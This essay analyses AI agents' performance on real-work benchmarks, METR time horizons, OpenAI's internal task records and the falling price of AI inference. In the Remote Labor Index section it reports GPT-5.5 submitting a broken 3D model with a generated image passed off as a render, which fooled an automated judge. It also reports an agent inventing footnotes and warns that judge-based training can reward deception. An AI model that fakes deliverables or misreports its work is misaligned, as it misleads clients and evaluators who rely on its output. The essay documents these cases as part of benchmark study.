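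Each project consists of a brief, the input files and the professional's finished work. An AI agent gets the brief and the files, and three evaluators compare its work with the professional's. They decide by majority vote whether the agent's work satisfies the brief at least as well as the professional's and whether a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

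In October 2025, the best of six agents, Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5%, or six projects. These were mostly cheap projects, since Manus earned $1,720 of a possible $143,991, about 1.2%. Evaluators found poor quality in 46% of the agents' submissions, missing or incomplete parts in 36% and corrupted files in 18%. Failures included a video that lasted eight seconds instead of eight minutes. The successes were mainly in audio editing, image generation, report writing and code for interactive charts.

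The evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time, but this is weak evidence that they judge reliably, because two people who each rejected 97.5% of the work at random would agree 95% of the time. Agreement will be stronger evidence once more of the work is good enough that evaluators could reasonably disagree about it. Mazeika and colleagues expect the agreement rate to fall as the agents' work becomes more complex.

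The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that by mid-2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had scored 15.8%, ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 at 8.3% and GPT-5.5 at 6.3%. Fable 5 initially scored 16.1%. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* explains that evaluators had assessed only 218 of the 240 projects when the US government restricted access to the model. Fable 5 would have scored 14.6% if it had failed the other 22. The revised score of 15.8% would match 38 passes out of 240. If the projects were a random sample of such work, the 95% confidence interval would be about 12% to 21%, well above the interval of 1% to 5% for Manus.

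The best rate rose sixfold, from 2.5% in October 2025 to 15.8%, which is 3.8 times the 4.17% scored by the previous leader, Claude Opus 4.6. The Center and the press both wrote that the best rate had "more than quadrupled" in under eight months, which understates the rise since October 2025 and slightly overstates the rise from Claude Opus 4.6.

The rise is due partly to better models and partly to the Center's improvements to the set-up. The newer agents work on a virtual desktop with more than 30 professional programs, have up to 24 hours per project, and revise their work until a second agent, acting as a demanding client, is satisfied or the budget runs out. The budget was $50 per project, or $150 for Fable 5 because its tokens are more expensive. The median project had cost its client $200, so the cost of computation isn't trivial by either measure.

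The Center also tried an automated judge. It tuned the judge on earlier models until its scores matched the human ones, then applied it to two models it had never assessed. The judge scored GPT-5.5 at 17.9% and Opus 4.8 at 18.8%, while the human scores were 6.3% and 8.3%. It could not catch some of the deceptions. On one architecture project, GPT-5.5 submitted a malformed 3D model of a bathroom with an attractive picture that was supposed to show it but came from an image generator. An evaluator has to open the 3D model to notice, and current agents are bad at operating such software. The automated judge ranked the models almost correctly, so it may be good enough to show which model is ahead. But forecast dates depend on absolute scores, for which an error of this size would be serious.

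### How GPT-5.5 can score 85% on one test and 6% on the other

Both scores are for GPT-5.5, so a difference between models can't explain the gap. OpenAI also tested the model on Expert-SWE, an internal collection of long coding assignments.

| Test | Human time | Material | What counts as success | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | About 7 hours on average | Largely documents, spreadsheets and slides | At least a tie with a professional | 84.9% |
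| Expert-SWE | Median 20 hours | Software | OpenAI's internal scoring | 73.1% |
| Remote Labor Index | Median 11.5 hours, mean 28.9 | 3D models, video, audio, design, data | As good as the professional's version and acceptable to a client | 6.3% |

Project length doesn't seem to explain GPT-5.5's 6.3% automation rate on the Remote Labor Index. The Center for AI Safety found that success rates on the Index stay flat or rise slightly as the human time increases. If an agent got each part of a project right 85% of the time, and one bad part made the client reject the whole, a project with 17 parts would succeed 0.85¹⁷ = 6.3% of the time, but longer projects would also fail more often than shorter ones. Expert-SWE is further evidence against length as the explanation, because its median assignment is longer than the Index's and GPT-5.5 still completes nearly three quarters of them. However, OpenAI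 wrote and scored that test itself, and outsiders can't check it.

The choice of tasks probably matters more. Mazeika and colleagues describe GDPval as a test of activities that many professions share, such as writing, web search and administration, and these make up a small part of the freelance market. The successes on the Index came disproportionately from such activities or from fields with specialised AI tools, such as image generation. Most of the other projects require an agent to operate graphical software and judge by eye or ear whether the result is right. For example, a skilled musician can transcribe a piece of music quickly, but the models the Center tested could not.

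The tests also differ in how much detail their requests include. GDPval gives the model the full context, and GPT-5's scores fell without it. The brief for one animated advertisement on the Index came with only a recorded voice-over, so the agent had to invent all the visuals.

The two benchmarks also define success differently. On GDPval, an expert picks the better of two unlabelled pieces of work, so a clear layout can make up for a minor omission. On the Index, evaluators know which version is the professional's and look for reasons a client would refuse the other one. Both rules are defensible, but only the second comes close to measuring whether a client would pay for the work. Nobody has published an experiment that changes one of these features at a time, so how much each contributes to the gap in scores is a matter of judgement.

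Both scores can therefore be accurate for the same model. The date when the economists' premise might hold depends heavily on the type of problem. AI already produces an acceptable financial summary or policy memo on most attempts when someone has specified the job well, but it rarely produces an acceptable building design.

### What workers think of AI's answers

*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) covers far more kinds of work than GDPval, which has 44 occupations, or the Remote Labor Index, which has 240 projects, but its test is simpler. The researchers, from the FutureTech group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), started with the US Department of Labor's catalogue of occupational tasks. They used GPT-4 to select tasks where a language model might cut the time needed by at least 10%, and wrote 12,078 specific examples of 6,648 tasks.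 For each example, five of the 41 models gave a text answer, and people with experience of the job scored the answers from 1 to 9 as a manager would. A score of 7 means the answer meets the minimum requirements without editing, 8 means it matches an average worker's, and 9 means it is better than an average worker's.

Across all models, old and new, 60% of the answers scored at least 7, about 50% scored at least 8 and 27% scored 9. The share of minimally sufficient answers was 69% in installation, maintenance and repair, about 56% in management, finance and computing, and 50% in law. The models thus did some of their worst work in the well-paid professions that economists usually have in mind.

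Task length made surprisingly little difference. Success rates were about 6.6 percentage points lower on tasks that take a person ten times as long. For the best models of mid-2024, the fitted curve gives 67% on six-minute tasks, 60% on 90-minute tasks and 44% on five-day tasks. By the third quarter of 2025, the rate on 90-minute tasks had passed 70%, and the rates on the other tasks had risen at a similar pace.

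Mertens and colleagues call this pattern a rising tide, in contrast to a crashing wave, in which AI goes quickly from almost always failing to almost always succeeding at tasks of a given length. METR's results look more like a wave, because the success rate falls about four times as steeply with task length (in log-odds) as it does in the MIT results. Errors in the workers' time estimates could flatten the MIT curve, but the typical estimate would have to be wrong by a factor of 5.5 to explain the whole difference. Mertens and colleagues think a more likely reason is that the two studies used different kinds of tasks.

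The survey's design may also have contributed. Every prompt contained all the information needed, and the models had to answer in at most 700 words. When a task takes a person several days and the answer fits on two pages, much of that time probably goes into gathering information that the models were given. The survey is therefore better evidence about the last step of long tasks than about the whole of them.

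Time horizons are also misleading when success rates hardly depend on task length, because a small improvement in the rate then moves the horizon a long way. In the survey, the task length at which models reach a given success rate doubled every 2.7 months, faster than in METR's tests, but the success rate at any fixed length rose by only 8 to 10 percentage points a year. Mertens and colleagues therefore rightly prefer to measure the speed of progress by the change in success rates.

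They project that if the trend continues, AI will produce minimally sufficient answers to most of these tasks 88% to 97% of the time by 2030, depending on the length of the task. For work better than an average worker's, the range is 78% to 91%. AI would reach near-perfect success rates at average quality around 2035. They consider this a fast scenario, because the growth in computing power behind recent progress may not last.

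### One set of scores, three dates

These projections depend on the shape of the curve as well as on the data. A percentage can't go above 100, so a rising benchmark score has to level off eventually, and forecasters have to decide how. The best score on the Remote Labor Index was 2.5% in October 2025 and 15.8% eight months later. A straight line, an exponential and an S-shaped curve can all pass exactly through both points, but they lead to different forecasts.

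Each month, the straight line adds a fixed number of points to the score, while the exponential multiplies the score by a fixed factor. The S-curve, here a logistic one, multiplies the odds of success, p/(1 − p), by a fixed factor each month. The odds were 0.026 in October 2025 and 0.188 in mid-2026, 7.3 times as high.

| Curve through both scores | What stays constant | Months from mid-2026 to 50% | To 90% | To 99% |
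|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 1.7 points a month | 21 | 45 | 50 |
| Exponential | Doubling every 3 months | 5 | 7.5 | 8 |
| S-curve | Odds × 7.3 every 8 months | 7 | 16 | 25 |

The automation rate would reach 90% in early 2027 if it grew exponentially, in autumn 2027 if it followed an S-curve, and in early 2030 if it rose in a straight line. The three-year spread comes entirely from the choice of curve. None of these dates is a serious forecast, because they are extrapolated from two scores from different set-ups.

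More data would help less than one might expect, because an S-curve looks like an exponential at first, as with METR's time horizons, and is almost straight in the middle, from about 20% to 80%. The roughly linear rise on GDPval up to 2025 is what an S-curve would produce around the halfway mark, so it doesn't justify extending a straight line to 100%.

Later GDPval scores allow a rough check on different ways of extrapolating AI progress. GPT-4o scored 13.7%, and 15 months later Claude Opus 4.1 scored 47.6%. Extending those two scores to April 2026 gives about 66% with a straight line, 70% with an S-curve and 92% with an exponential. GPT-5.5 scored 84.9%. If the graders were equally strict, progress was faster than the line or the S-curve predicted, but the exponential would have passed the maximum score of 100% about a month later.

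There is at least a reason to expect an S-curve. If the difficulty of a benchmark's tasks follows a bell curve and the models' ability rises steadily, the score rises slowly at first, then quickly as models become able to do the many tasks of middling difficulty, then slowly again through the hardest ones. But the difficulty may be distributed differently. If a fifth of the projects on the Index need a skill that models aren't acquiring at all, such as playtesting a real-time game, the score will stall at 80%. Disagreement among graders can also keep the score below 100%, even when the work is excellent.

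The upper end of the success-rate scale matters most for the claim that AI will solve problems at trivial cost, since the cost formulas with human fallback require success rates of at least 90% or 99%. Going from 90% to 99% takes slightly longer than going from 50% to 90% on a logistic curve, but less than a quarter as long on a straight line. The MIT survey's forecast also depends on the choice of curve. AI's success rate on tasks of an hour and a half rose by about eight percentage points a year, and a straight line would take it from 70% to 100% by 2029. Mertens and colleagues use an S-curve, so they expect near-perfect results several years later. A different S-shaped formula gave them similar answers, but they warn that other curves might not.

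### Do these scores predict automation?

Even a correct forecast of a benchmark score may be a poor guide to how AI affects work. In *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026), an Epoch AI staff member argues that benchmarks are weak leading indicators of automation. He says GPT-5.2 matched professionals on GDPval within months of the benchmark's release, yet AI's effects on the economy remained muted. He attributes this gap to the need to run benchmarks quickly and often, which favours clean tasks with a definite end.

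Patwardhan and colleagues note that electricity and computers took years or decades to spread through the economy after they worked. A test can measure AI's ability correctly long before firms reorganise to use it, so the muted effects are not by themselves strong evidence against the GDPval results. The same delay means a GDPval score is not a measure of the share of work that AI has taken over or will soon take over.

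The Epoch writer's experiment is more informative. He gave AI agents three tasks from his own work and spent 30 to 60 minutes on each. One agent rebuilt the interactive website for an economic model, but the new site's predictions differed wildly from the original's. Another wrote an article that still had so many small errors after two rounds of comments that he would rather have started again. A third was asked to copy a finished article from Google Docs to the newsletter service Substack and to Epoch's website, which takes him about two hours. It copied the main text to Substack but made up the footnotes.

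He put the chance of success by the end of 2026 at 10% for the website, 5% for the article and 10% for the copying. He gave even odds of success by late 2027 for the website, late 2028 or early 2029 for the article, and mid-2028 for the copying. He found the article easier to produce than the website but expected AI to master it later, partly because developers can't easily score good writing, which makes it hard to train for. Three tasks and one judge, who wanted articles in his own style, can't represent office work in general, and stronger models have come out since February 2026.

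He doesn't expect to lose his job when AI can do all three. Once a model writes better podcast questions than he does, for example, the hard part becomes following up on the guest's answers, a task no one had thought to list. He thinks forecasters who reduce a job to a few tasks and predict when AI will manage them will name dates that are too early. This objection is weaker against the economists' premise, which concerns problems rather than jobs. A client who buys a single analysis doesn't need the analyst's other skills, unless the hard part was working out which analysis to buy.

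## Reliability, judgment and the gap between tests and real work

Benchmark scores are averages over tasks that researchers chose partly because they could score them. People who pay for work care whether their particular job is done right, and they often describe that job badly. AI can therefore do well on a test without meeting the second of the four conditions, which is to succeed dependably across a whole class of problems.

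### Why 50% is a low bar

In May 2026, METR's result for Claude Mythos Preview led the forecaster Peter Wildeford to worry that nobody could measure the limits of AI any more. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that METR's tasks had become too easy only if AI needed to succeed just 50% of the time. If it had to succeed 80% or 95% of the time, the same tasks would leave plenty of room for improvement. He considers unreliability the central problem of generative AI, and a chart of 50% horizons doesn't show whether that problem is being solved.

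The objection is strongest when other people build on the work. A company's annual accounts combine figures from many employees, who rely on one another's numbers without redoing them. If ten such figures were each right half the time, all ten would be right about once in a thousand attempts. If each were right 99% of the time, all ten would be right about 90% of the time.

The objection is weaker where someone reviews every result anyway. In the example of the $600 job, even a 50% success rate brought the cost of an accepted solution down to $162. Success rates also vary between jobs. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks near its horizon, and a user who learns to recognise such jobs can get dependable work from a model with a poor average.

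Marcus also guessed that Mythos Preview would automate less than 20% of the projects on the Remote Labor Index, and perhaps less than 10%. Claude Fable 5, a later Anthropic model, scored 15.8%, so the guess looks sound.

### Reading a 99% horizon off the curve

METR estimated the horizon of Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more for 50% success and about three hours for 80%. These two values determine the slope of the logistic curve that METR fits to a model's results. They are log₂(16/3) ≈ 2.42 doublings apart, so β = ln 4/2.42 ≈ 0.574. At 99% success the odds are 99 to 1, which gives

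99% horizon = 16 hours × 2^(−ln 99/0.574) ≈ 3.7 minutes

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam puts the 80% horizon at four hours. This estimate makes the curve steeper and the 99% horizon longer.

| Success rate | Task length if the 80% horizon is 3 hours | If it is 4 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16 hours | 16 hours |
| 80% | 3 hours | 4 hours |
| 90% | 68 minutes | 107 minutes |
| 95% | 27 minutes | 51 minutes |
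| 99% | 4 minutes | 10 minutes |

If the slope stays the same, models reach 99% success at a given task length 6.6 to 8 doublings after they reach 50%. That takes 24 to 29 months if the doubling time is 3.6 months, and about four to five years if it is seven months. In November, METR estimated the newest models' 50% horizon at roughly a working week. With the same slope, that would lengthen the 99% horizon from four minutes to only about nine.

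The four-minute figure is an extrapolation from the curve, not a METR measurement, and it lies far outside the range the data can test. Even if a model passed all 228 tasks in TH1.1, we could conclude with 95% confidence only that its success rate on such tasks is above 98.7%. If faulty scoring rejected correct work on two tasks in a hundred, no model could reach 99% at any task length. The formula can also make a model look less dependable when its result at 50% improves. If Mythos Preview's true 50% horizon were 24 hours and its 80% horizon still three hours, its estimated 99% horizon would fall to a minute and a half.

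METR's curve assumes that each doubling of the time a human needs makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Fithian (2026) dropped this assumption in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, when he recalculated the horizons of 26 AI models on 228 tasks. He found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between two and 30 minutes of human time and rises almost steadily outside that range. The readings of four and ten minutes both fall in this nearly flat range. A model that succeeded on 99% of four-minute tasks would therefore probably do almost as well on half-hour ones, and a tiny change in its success rate could move its 99% horizon from one end of the range to the other.

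The exact number of minutes therefore means little. It is safer to conclude that the gap between 50% and 99% is large, though nobody has measured that either.

### How often agents succeed at OpenAI's own work

Records from inside AI companies show how agents perform on real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a report published on 18 November, covers tasks that the company's research staff gave to coding agents. Of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, agents completed 23% without human help in March and 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

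Success rates varied even more by kind of work. Between 1 August and 18 October, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run and serve finished models. Their success rate was 72% for answering technical questions and 29% for building environments to train and test models, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* also reports success rates of 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure.

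These rates are estimates. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a September report with the same main title, explains how the company made the first set. An AI agent classified each task as a success or a failure, and OpenAI left out tasks with uncertain outcomes. It grouped the tasks by the estimated time a person would need. OpenAI updated the method for the November figures, so the two reports' figures may not be comparable.

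Leaving out uncertain outcomes can change a success rate substantially. If 30 of 100 tasks have uncertain outcomes and 32 of the other 70 are successes, the reported rate is 46%, but the true rate could be anything from 32% to 62%. An AI classifier may also report too many successes because it misses errors. TechRadar notes that apparently finished assignments can contain mistakes that take a person considerable work to correct.

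A further problem, which OpenAI acknowledges, is that researchers may have changed which tasks they hand over to agents, so the rise doesn't measure improvement in the models alone. This effect could be large because the rates differ so much between kinds of work. If monitoring, at 79%, made up a quarter of the tasks and serving code, at 25%, made up the rest, the overall rate would be 38.5%. If monitoring made up three quarters, the overall rate would be 65.5%. That shift would raise the rate by 27 points without any improvement in the agents, which is more than either rise that OpenAI reported.

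The September report gives some reason to suspect a shift of this kind. Agents' work on technical help and run monitoring grew notably between January and August, and these activities have the highest success rates. However, OpenAI found that researchers were also delegating higher-level and longer tasks more often, and people tend to give harder tasks to better models, which would hide some of the improvement. Only success rates for the same kinds of task in both months would show which effect was larger.

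### Naam's comparison of real and benchmark horizons

Naam used the companies' records to calculate time horizons for their internal work. Google published a chart like OpenAI's when it announced Gemini 4 Argon, but it covered only one period. Naam found that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and about 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates that convert ECI scores into METR horizons are about six hours for Google, 41 times as long, and about nine hours for OpenAI, 33 times as long. The gap is more than a hundredfold for the original *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which AI takes over AI research.

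Part of the gap comes from METR's practice of timing people who are new to a project. Naam cites an estimate that someone who knows the field could finish in as little as a tenth of the time. If OpenAI's estimates of human time assume an experienced insider, a task it puts at 16 minutes could be a task of two and a half hours on METR's scale. The remaining gaps would then be 3.3-fold and 4.1-fold, or about two doublings, which take six or seven months at the pace METR currently measures. If OpenAI and METR measured human time the same way, the full gaps would put real work 18 or 19 months behind the tests.

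Naam accepts that exponential growth makes up for even a 100-fold gap in seven doublings. His more important claim is that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than the METR trend or *AI 2027* predicted. The published success rates allow a rough check. The middles of the two time bands, on a logarithmic scale, are about 2.8 and 5.7 hours, exactly one doubling apart. Drawing METR's type of curve through the two success rates for each month gives these horizons:

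| Horizon on OpenAI's internal tasks | March 2026 | October 2026 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 5 months |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

Naam's claim about slow growth holds for the time horizon at an 80% success rate but not at 50%, where the horizon grew nearly as fast as on METR's tests. The curve of success rate against task length flattened between March and October because the odds of success rose more on longer tasks than on shorter ones.

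The 80% figures are much less certain because they lie far below two hours, where the shorter band begins. If the October rate for the longer tasks were 32% instead of 35%, the 80% horizon would be 28 minutes instead of 16. Naam worked from OpenAI's monthly series, which may be firmer evidence than two bands. But the changing mix of tasks affects that series too, and his trend covers only four months. There is good evidence that a gap exists between tests and real work, but not that it is widening.

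Naam had already raised his OpenAI figure to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests and for faults in the agents' tools, so its match with the 16 minutes in the table is partly a coincidence. The adjustment is reasonable, because METR gives its agents full instructions and nobody can complete an impossible task. But its size matters a lot at the 80% success level. If a tenth of the requests are impossible, an agent that completes 80% of the possible ones has a measured success rate of only 72%. On the October curve, the task length for 72% is almost twice the length for 80%. If a fifth are impossible, even a perfect agent would reach only 80%. Naam says the uncertainty doesn't change his conclusions much. He is right about the level, since a factor of two leaves most of a 33-fold gap, but an adjustment that varied from month to month could easily distort the growth rate.

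Naam credits *AI 2027* with warning that real work could require much longer benchmark horizons. According to Newsroom America, OpenAI says its models do worse on tasks from its employees than on METR's original tasks, though people disagree about how to interpret this.

Evidence from Anthropic casts doubt on the idea that progress will be slow because AI can work unaided only for short periods. METR's study of the company found that its models' scores have grown much faster since October 2025. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement), the blogger thezvi quotes METR's finding that AI speeds up research there mainly by assisting people, not by working alone. An agent that needs help after 20 minutes can still save a researcher days. But Anthropic redacted the most important evidence from the published study, according to Mother Jones'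 *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), so outsiders can't check how much of the acceleration came from AI.

Unaided success matters more to the economists' premise than to AI research, because professionals still have to spend time on a task when AI only assists them. A test conducted outside the AI companies also supports Naam's view of the level of performance. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's work. None of them, including the two with the highest ECI scores, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

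### Are METR's tasks too tidy?

Witkin had called METR's tasks artificial before the companies published their records. Much of his case comes from METR's own 2025 study, which lists five differences between its tasks and real ones:

- A program can score every task, which limits how open-ended it can be.
- The agent never has to cooperate or compete with other agents.
- Few tasks require it to use a scarce resource efficiently.
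- Few tasks punish a single mistake.
- The environment typically stays much the same unless the agent changes it.

Each difference probably makes the tests easier than real work. The fourth is directly relevant to reliability, because an agent that deletes the wrong file in a test can often restore it and still pass, while the same mistake on a live system may do harm within seconds, before the agent can restore the file.

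METR divided these differences into 16 "messiness factors" and scored its longer tasks on them. No model in the 2025 study succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half. Witkin thinks this should have been METR's main result. Those models are now old, so the result is weak evidence of current ability, and it doesn't show that progress on messy tasks is slow. OpenAI's agents doubled their success rate on real two-to-four-hour tasks in seven months, although a changing mix of tasks may explain some of the increase.

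METR largely accepts the criticism about realism but still treats the growth in horizons as informative. It said in 2025 that capabilities were clearly rising very fast in some sense, but that it was "unclear how this corresponds to real-world impact". The new TH2 collection includes more open-ended tasks.

Witkin also thinks models may have seen some of the answers. Most of METR's 2025 tasks longer than a minute came from a collection called HCAST. He traced 35 of the study's 46 groups of related HCAST tasks and found that 11 had public solutions and ten more were public without solutions. Models trained on internet text could have memorised some of these. If newer models had memorised more than older ones, the trend would look too steep. TH2 should suffer less from this problem if METR has kept its new tasks private.

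He also criticizes METR for paying the people it timed by the hour, which gave them a reason to work slowly, although METR also paid bonuses for speed. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, has since tested how much errors in the human times matter by rerunning METR's analysis with those times treated as uncertain. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3, and including failed human attempts would raise them by 28% to 47%.

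ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR had given the harder tasks to more skilled people, because only METR has the data needed to check. If it did, the long tasks would look shorter than they are, and the growth in time horizons would look too slow.

### METR's tests of judgment

METR's November 2026 report also covers tasks that a program can't score. In one, models had to design new evaluations of AI. METR's researchers do this work themselves, so they could judge whether a proposal would be useful to them. A good evaluation has to measure something worth knowing and be hard to pass by a shortcut. The researchers found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review.

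METR nevertheless rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar" on evaluation design, compared with "clearly below the bar" for models from a year earlier. These two results are consistent only if a model can clear the bar without being useful in practice. METR staff made both ratings, so they depend on one organisation's taste, and a researcher elsewhere might have found some of the proposals useful.

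In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. The material may be the same as in METR's September tests of Opus 5.5, which used Language Model Conceptual Argumentation, a collection of rated conceptual arguments (METR, 2026). Those tests also included a version of the NanoGPT Speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. METR can judge a speedrun by the time taken to reach a fixed quality target, but it can judge a model's verdict on an argument only by comparing it with human verdicts, and thoughtful people disagree about arguments too. The result therefore shows that models differ from the human raters more than other people do, which doesn't quite show that they reason worse.

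OpenAI's researchers see a similar weakness. In iXBT's account of the November report, they say they are better than agents at choosing promising directions and at judging the quality of code, data and scientific writing. They attribute the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra mostly to people, although one said an agent had contributed important ideas. Another believes he still has a better sense of which ideas deserve attention but isn't at all confident that this will last. These researchers have first-hand experience, but their views may be biased because they are judging the part of their jobs they would least like to lose.

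### Why training favours checkable work

Reinforcement learning needs a score for every attempt. A developer might have a model practise on 10,000 problems and make 100 attempts at each, which is a million attempts. If the problems are coding tasks with automatic tests, a program can score all the attempts at little cost. If the task is to write legal memos, and an expert paid $75 an hour needs an hour to score each one, the scoring would cost $75 million and take 500 experts a full working year.

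An AI judge is cheaper, but a model can learn to raise its scores from the judge without doing better work. The automated judge for the Remote Labor Index missed some deceptive submissions, so training a model on its scores would reward deception.

Some work can't be scored quickly, however much developers spend. A firm may not know for years whether a new research direction was worth choosing, and it never learns what the rejected ones would have produced. If developers waited for such results, they would get only a few per year and could rarely tell good judgment from luck.

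For this reason, Marcus expects current methods to work best in coding and mathematics. He also credits much of the recent progress to conventional software connected to the models, such as code interpreters and checking tools. If he is right, progress should be slower in fields where such software can check little of the work. But developers could improve results without inventing a new kind of model in fields where someone can write a good checker.

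Most professions include both checkable and open-ended work. In law, a program can confirm that the cases cited in a brief exist and that a contract uses its terms consistently. But it may take a dispute years later to show whether the contract protects the client, and most contracts never lead to one. A manager can have software check a budget or a staff schedule, but if she reorganises a department, she can't observe how it would have performed without the change. Mathematical research includes both writing proofs that a computer can verify line by line and deciding which theorems are worth proving.

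On a 2025 science benchmark, GPT-5.2 scored 77% on olympiad-style problems, which have definite answers, but only 25% on open research tasks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 tops OpenAI's new FrontierScience test but struggles with real research problems*. Both scores were at the setting that used the most computation. At the low setting they were 67.5% and 18%, so extra computation raised both scores but did not narrow the gap.

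The forecast dates for law and management depend on how much of the progress on automatically checkable work carries over to other work. Some clearly does, since GDPval scores have risen steeply even though no program can fully score a policy memo or a nursing plan. METR's ratings for evaluation design also improved within a year. Experts can score some open-ended work, and a model that learns to check its own code for errors may also get better at checking a memo.

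The low success rates on real projects suggest that AI's gains carry over to real work only partly and slowly. In law, management and research, the evidence is more consistent with AI lagging behind its progress in software than with a permanent barrier. The lag is probably shortest for well-specified documents, such as a standard contract, and longest for decisions whose results take years to appear. METR can't yet quantify the lag. Matt Putz, one of its researchers, expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish, because each data point requires people to agree on what counts as good work.

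## How fast the price of a fixed level of ability falls

Agents still fail too often on real work, but progress toward the third condition, cheap computation, has been strong. Once one model reaches a given level of ability, cheaper models soon match it. Estimates of how fast the price falls range from less than twofold to 900-fold a year, largely because researchers measure different things.

The price of a fixed capability is the lowest price at which a user can buy a stated benchmark score at a given date. To track it, a researcher chooses a score and finds the cheapest model that reaches it at each date. The median posted price fell from about $30 per million tokens in early 2023 to under $0.50 in early 2026, according to *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026), but this doesn't measure the price of a fixed capability because the models on sale at the two dates differ in ability. *The Price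 of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) found that the price of a given model fell by only about 7% a year between January 2025 and July 2026, so users get cheaper ability mainly by switching to newer models.

### GPT-4's science score, from $37.50 to 12 cents

In a 2025 study, Epoch AI tracked the price of reaching fixed scores on six benchmarks. The table lists the models that in turn became the cheapest to match GPT-4's score of 33% on GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test.

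| Model | Release | Price per million tokens | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | $37.50 | 33% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | November 2023 | $15.00 | 50% |
| Mistral Large | February 2024 | $6.00 | 36% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | $0.50 | 33% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | May 2024 | $0.13 | 39% |
| Phi 4 | December 2024 | $0.12 | 53% |

The price fell 312-fold in 21 months, or 27-fold a year. Epoch AI reports 40-fold a year because it fitted a straight line to the logarithms of the prices, and that line falls from $53 to 8 cents. The choice of end date changes the rate even more. Most of the fall took place between late February and mid-May 2024, when the price went from $15 to 13 cents, and over the next seven months it fell by only one cent. A series that ended in mid-May would show a decline of more than 130-fold a year.

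Across all six benchmarks, the decline ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold a year. Judging by the fitted prices, the 900-fold rate comes from matching GPT-4o's score of 53% on GPQA, which cost $7.50 per million tokens in May 2024 and 12 cents in December. That is about a 60-fold fall in seven months, extrapolated to a full year. Epoch AI cautioned that the fastest declines were also the most recent and might not persist.

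### Why a later study found 5 to 10 times a year

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, estimate that the price of a given score falls only 5- to 10-fold a year. They calculate what it costs to run a model on a whole benchmark, by multiplying the tokens it used by their price, and fit this equation:

log(cost) = β₀ + β₁ × logit(score) + β₂ × t

Here, t is time in years and logit(score) is the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer. β₂ is the yearly change in log cost at a constant score, so the cost falls by a factor of e^(−β₂) each year. The main estimates leave out any model that scored lower and cost more than an earlier one, since a cost-conscious user would have no reason to choose it.

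The price of a fixed level of ability fell 5.3-fold a year on GPQA Diamond (90% interval 2.4 to 11.5) and 11.7-fold a year on AIME, a set of competition maths problems (5.3 to 25.9). On SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair, the estimated fall was 4.7-fold a year, but that estimate rests on 13 data points. Its interval runs from 0.7 to 32, so the data are also compatible with a rise in price.

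Gundlach and colleagues give three reasons why their rates are lower than Epoch's. They count the tokens each model uses, and newer models often write far more of them before answering. Their data covers April 2024 to November 2025, which leaves out the first year of the market and most of the steep drop in spring 2024 shown in the table above. They also have many more models per benchmark, with 53 data points in the main GPQA estimate, while six models determine Epoch's line for GPT-4's score.

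The price per token can be a very poor guide to the cost of completing a task. In the robot-control tests of *OpenRUA* (2026), the model with the lowest token prices cost $93.30 per successful task, while two others cost $18.90 and $11.20. The cost of a task can also fall while the price per token rises. OpenAI's o4-mini needed 43 million output tokens in April 2025 to answer about 27% of the problems in FrontierMath, a collection of very hard maths problems. GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million that December to do the same, according to Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026). The cost fell roughly threefold in eight months, even though each of GPT-5.2's tokens must have cost nearly three times as much.

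However, token counting can't explain the whole gap. On WeirdML, the benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems, the cost of reaching a given score halved about every two months between mid-2023 and mid-2025, a decline of about 64-fold a year. That cost is per task and includes every token. GPT-4 cost about 60 cents per task, and by 2025 Llama 3.3 70B matched its score for about a seventh of a cent. Different ways of fitting the trend give halving times from 1.7 to 2.4 months, or declines of 146-fold to 33-fold a year.

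The measured rate probably also depends on the starting point, because the price of a score falls very quickly soon after a model first reaches it and later has little further to fall. The WeirdML and Epoch series both begin with the first model to reach a score, which is usually expensive, so they cover the period when the price falls fastest. When Gundlach and colleagues grouped models by GPQA score, the price fell 31-fold a year in the highest group but only 1.7-fold in the lowest.

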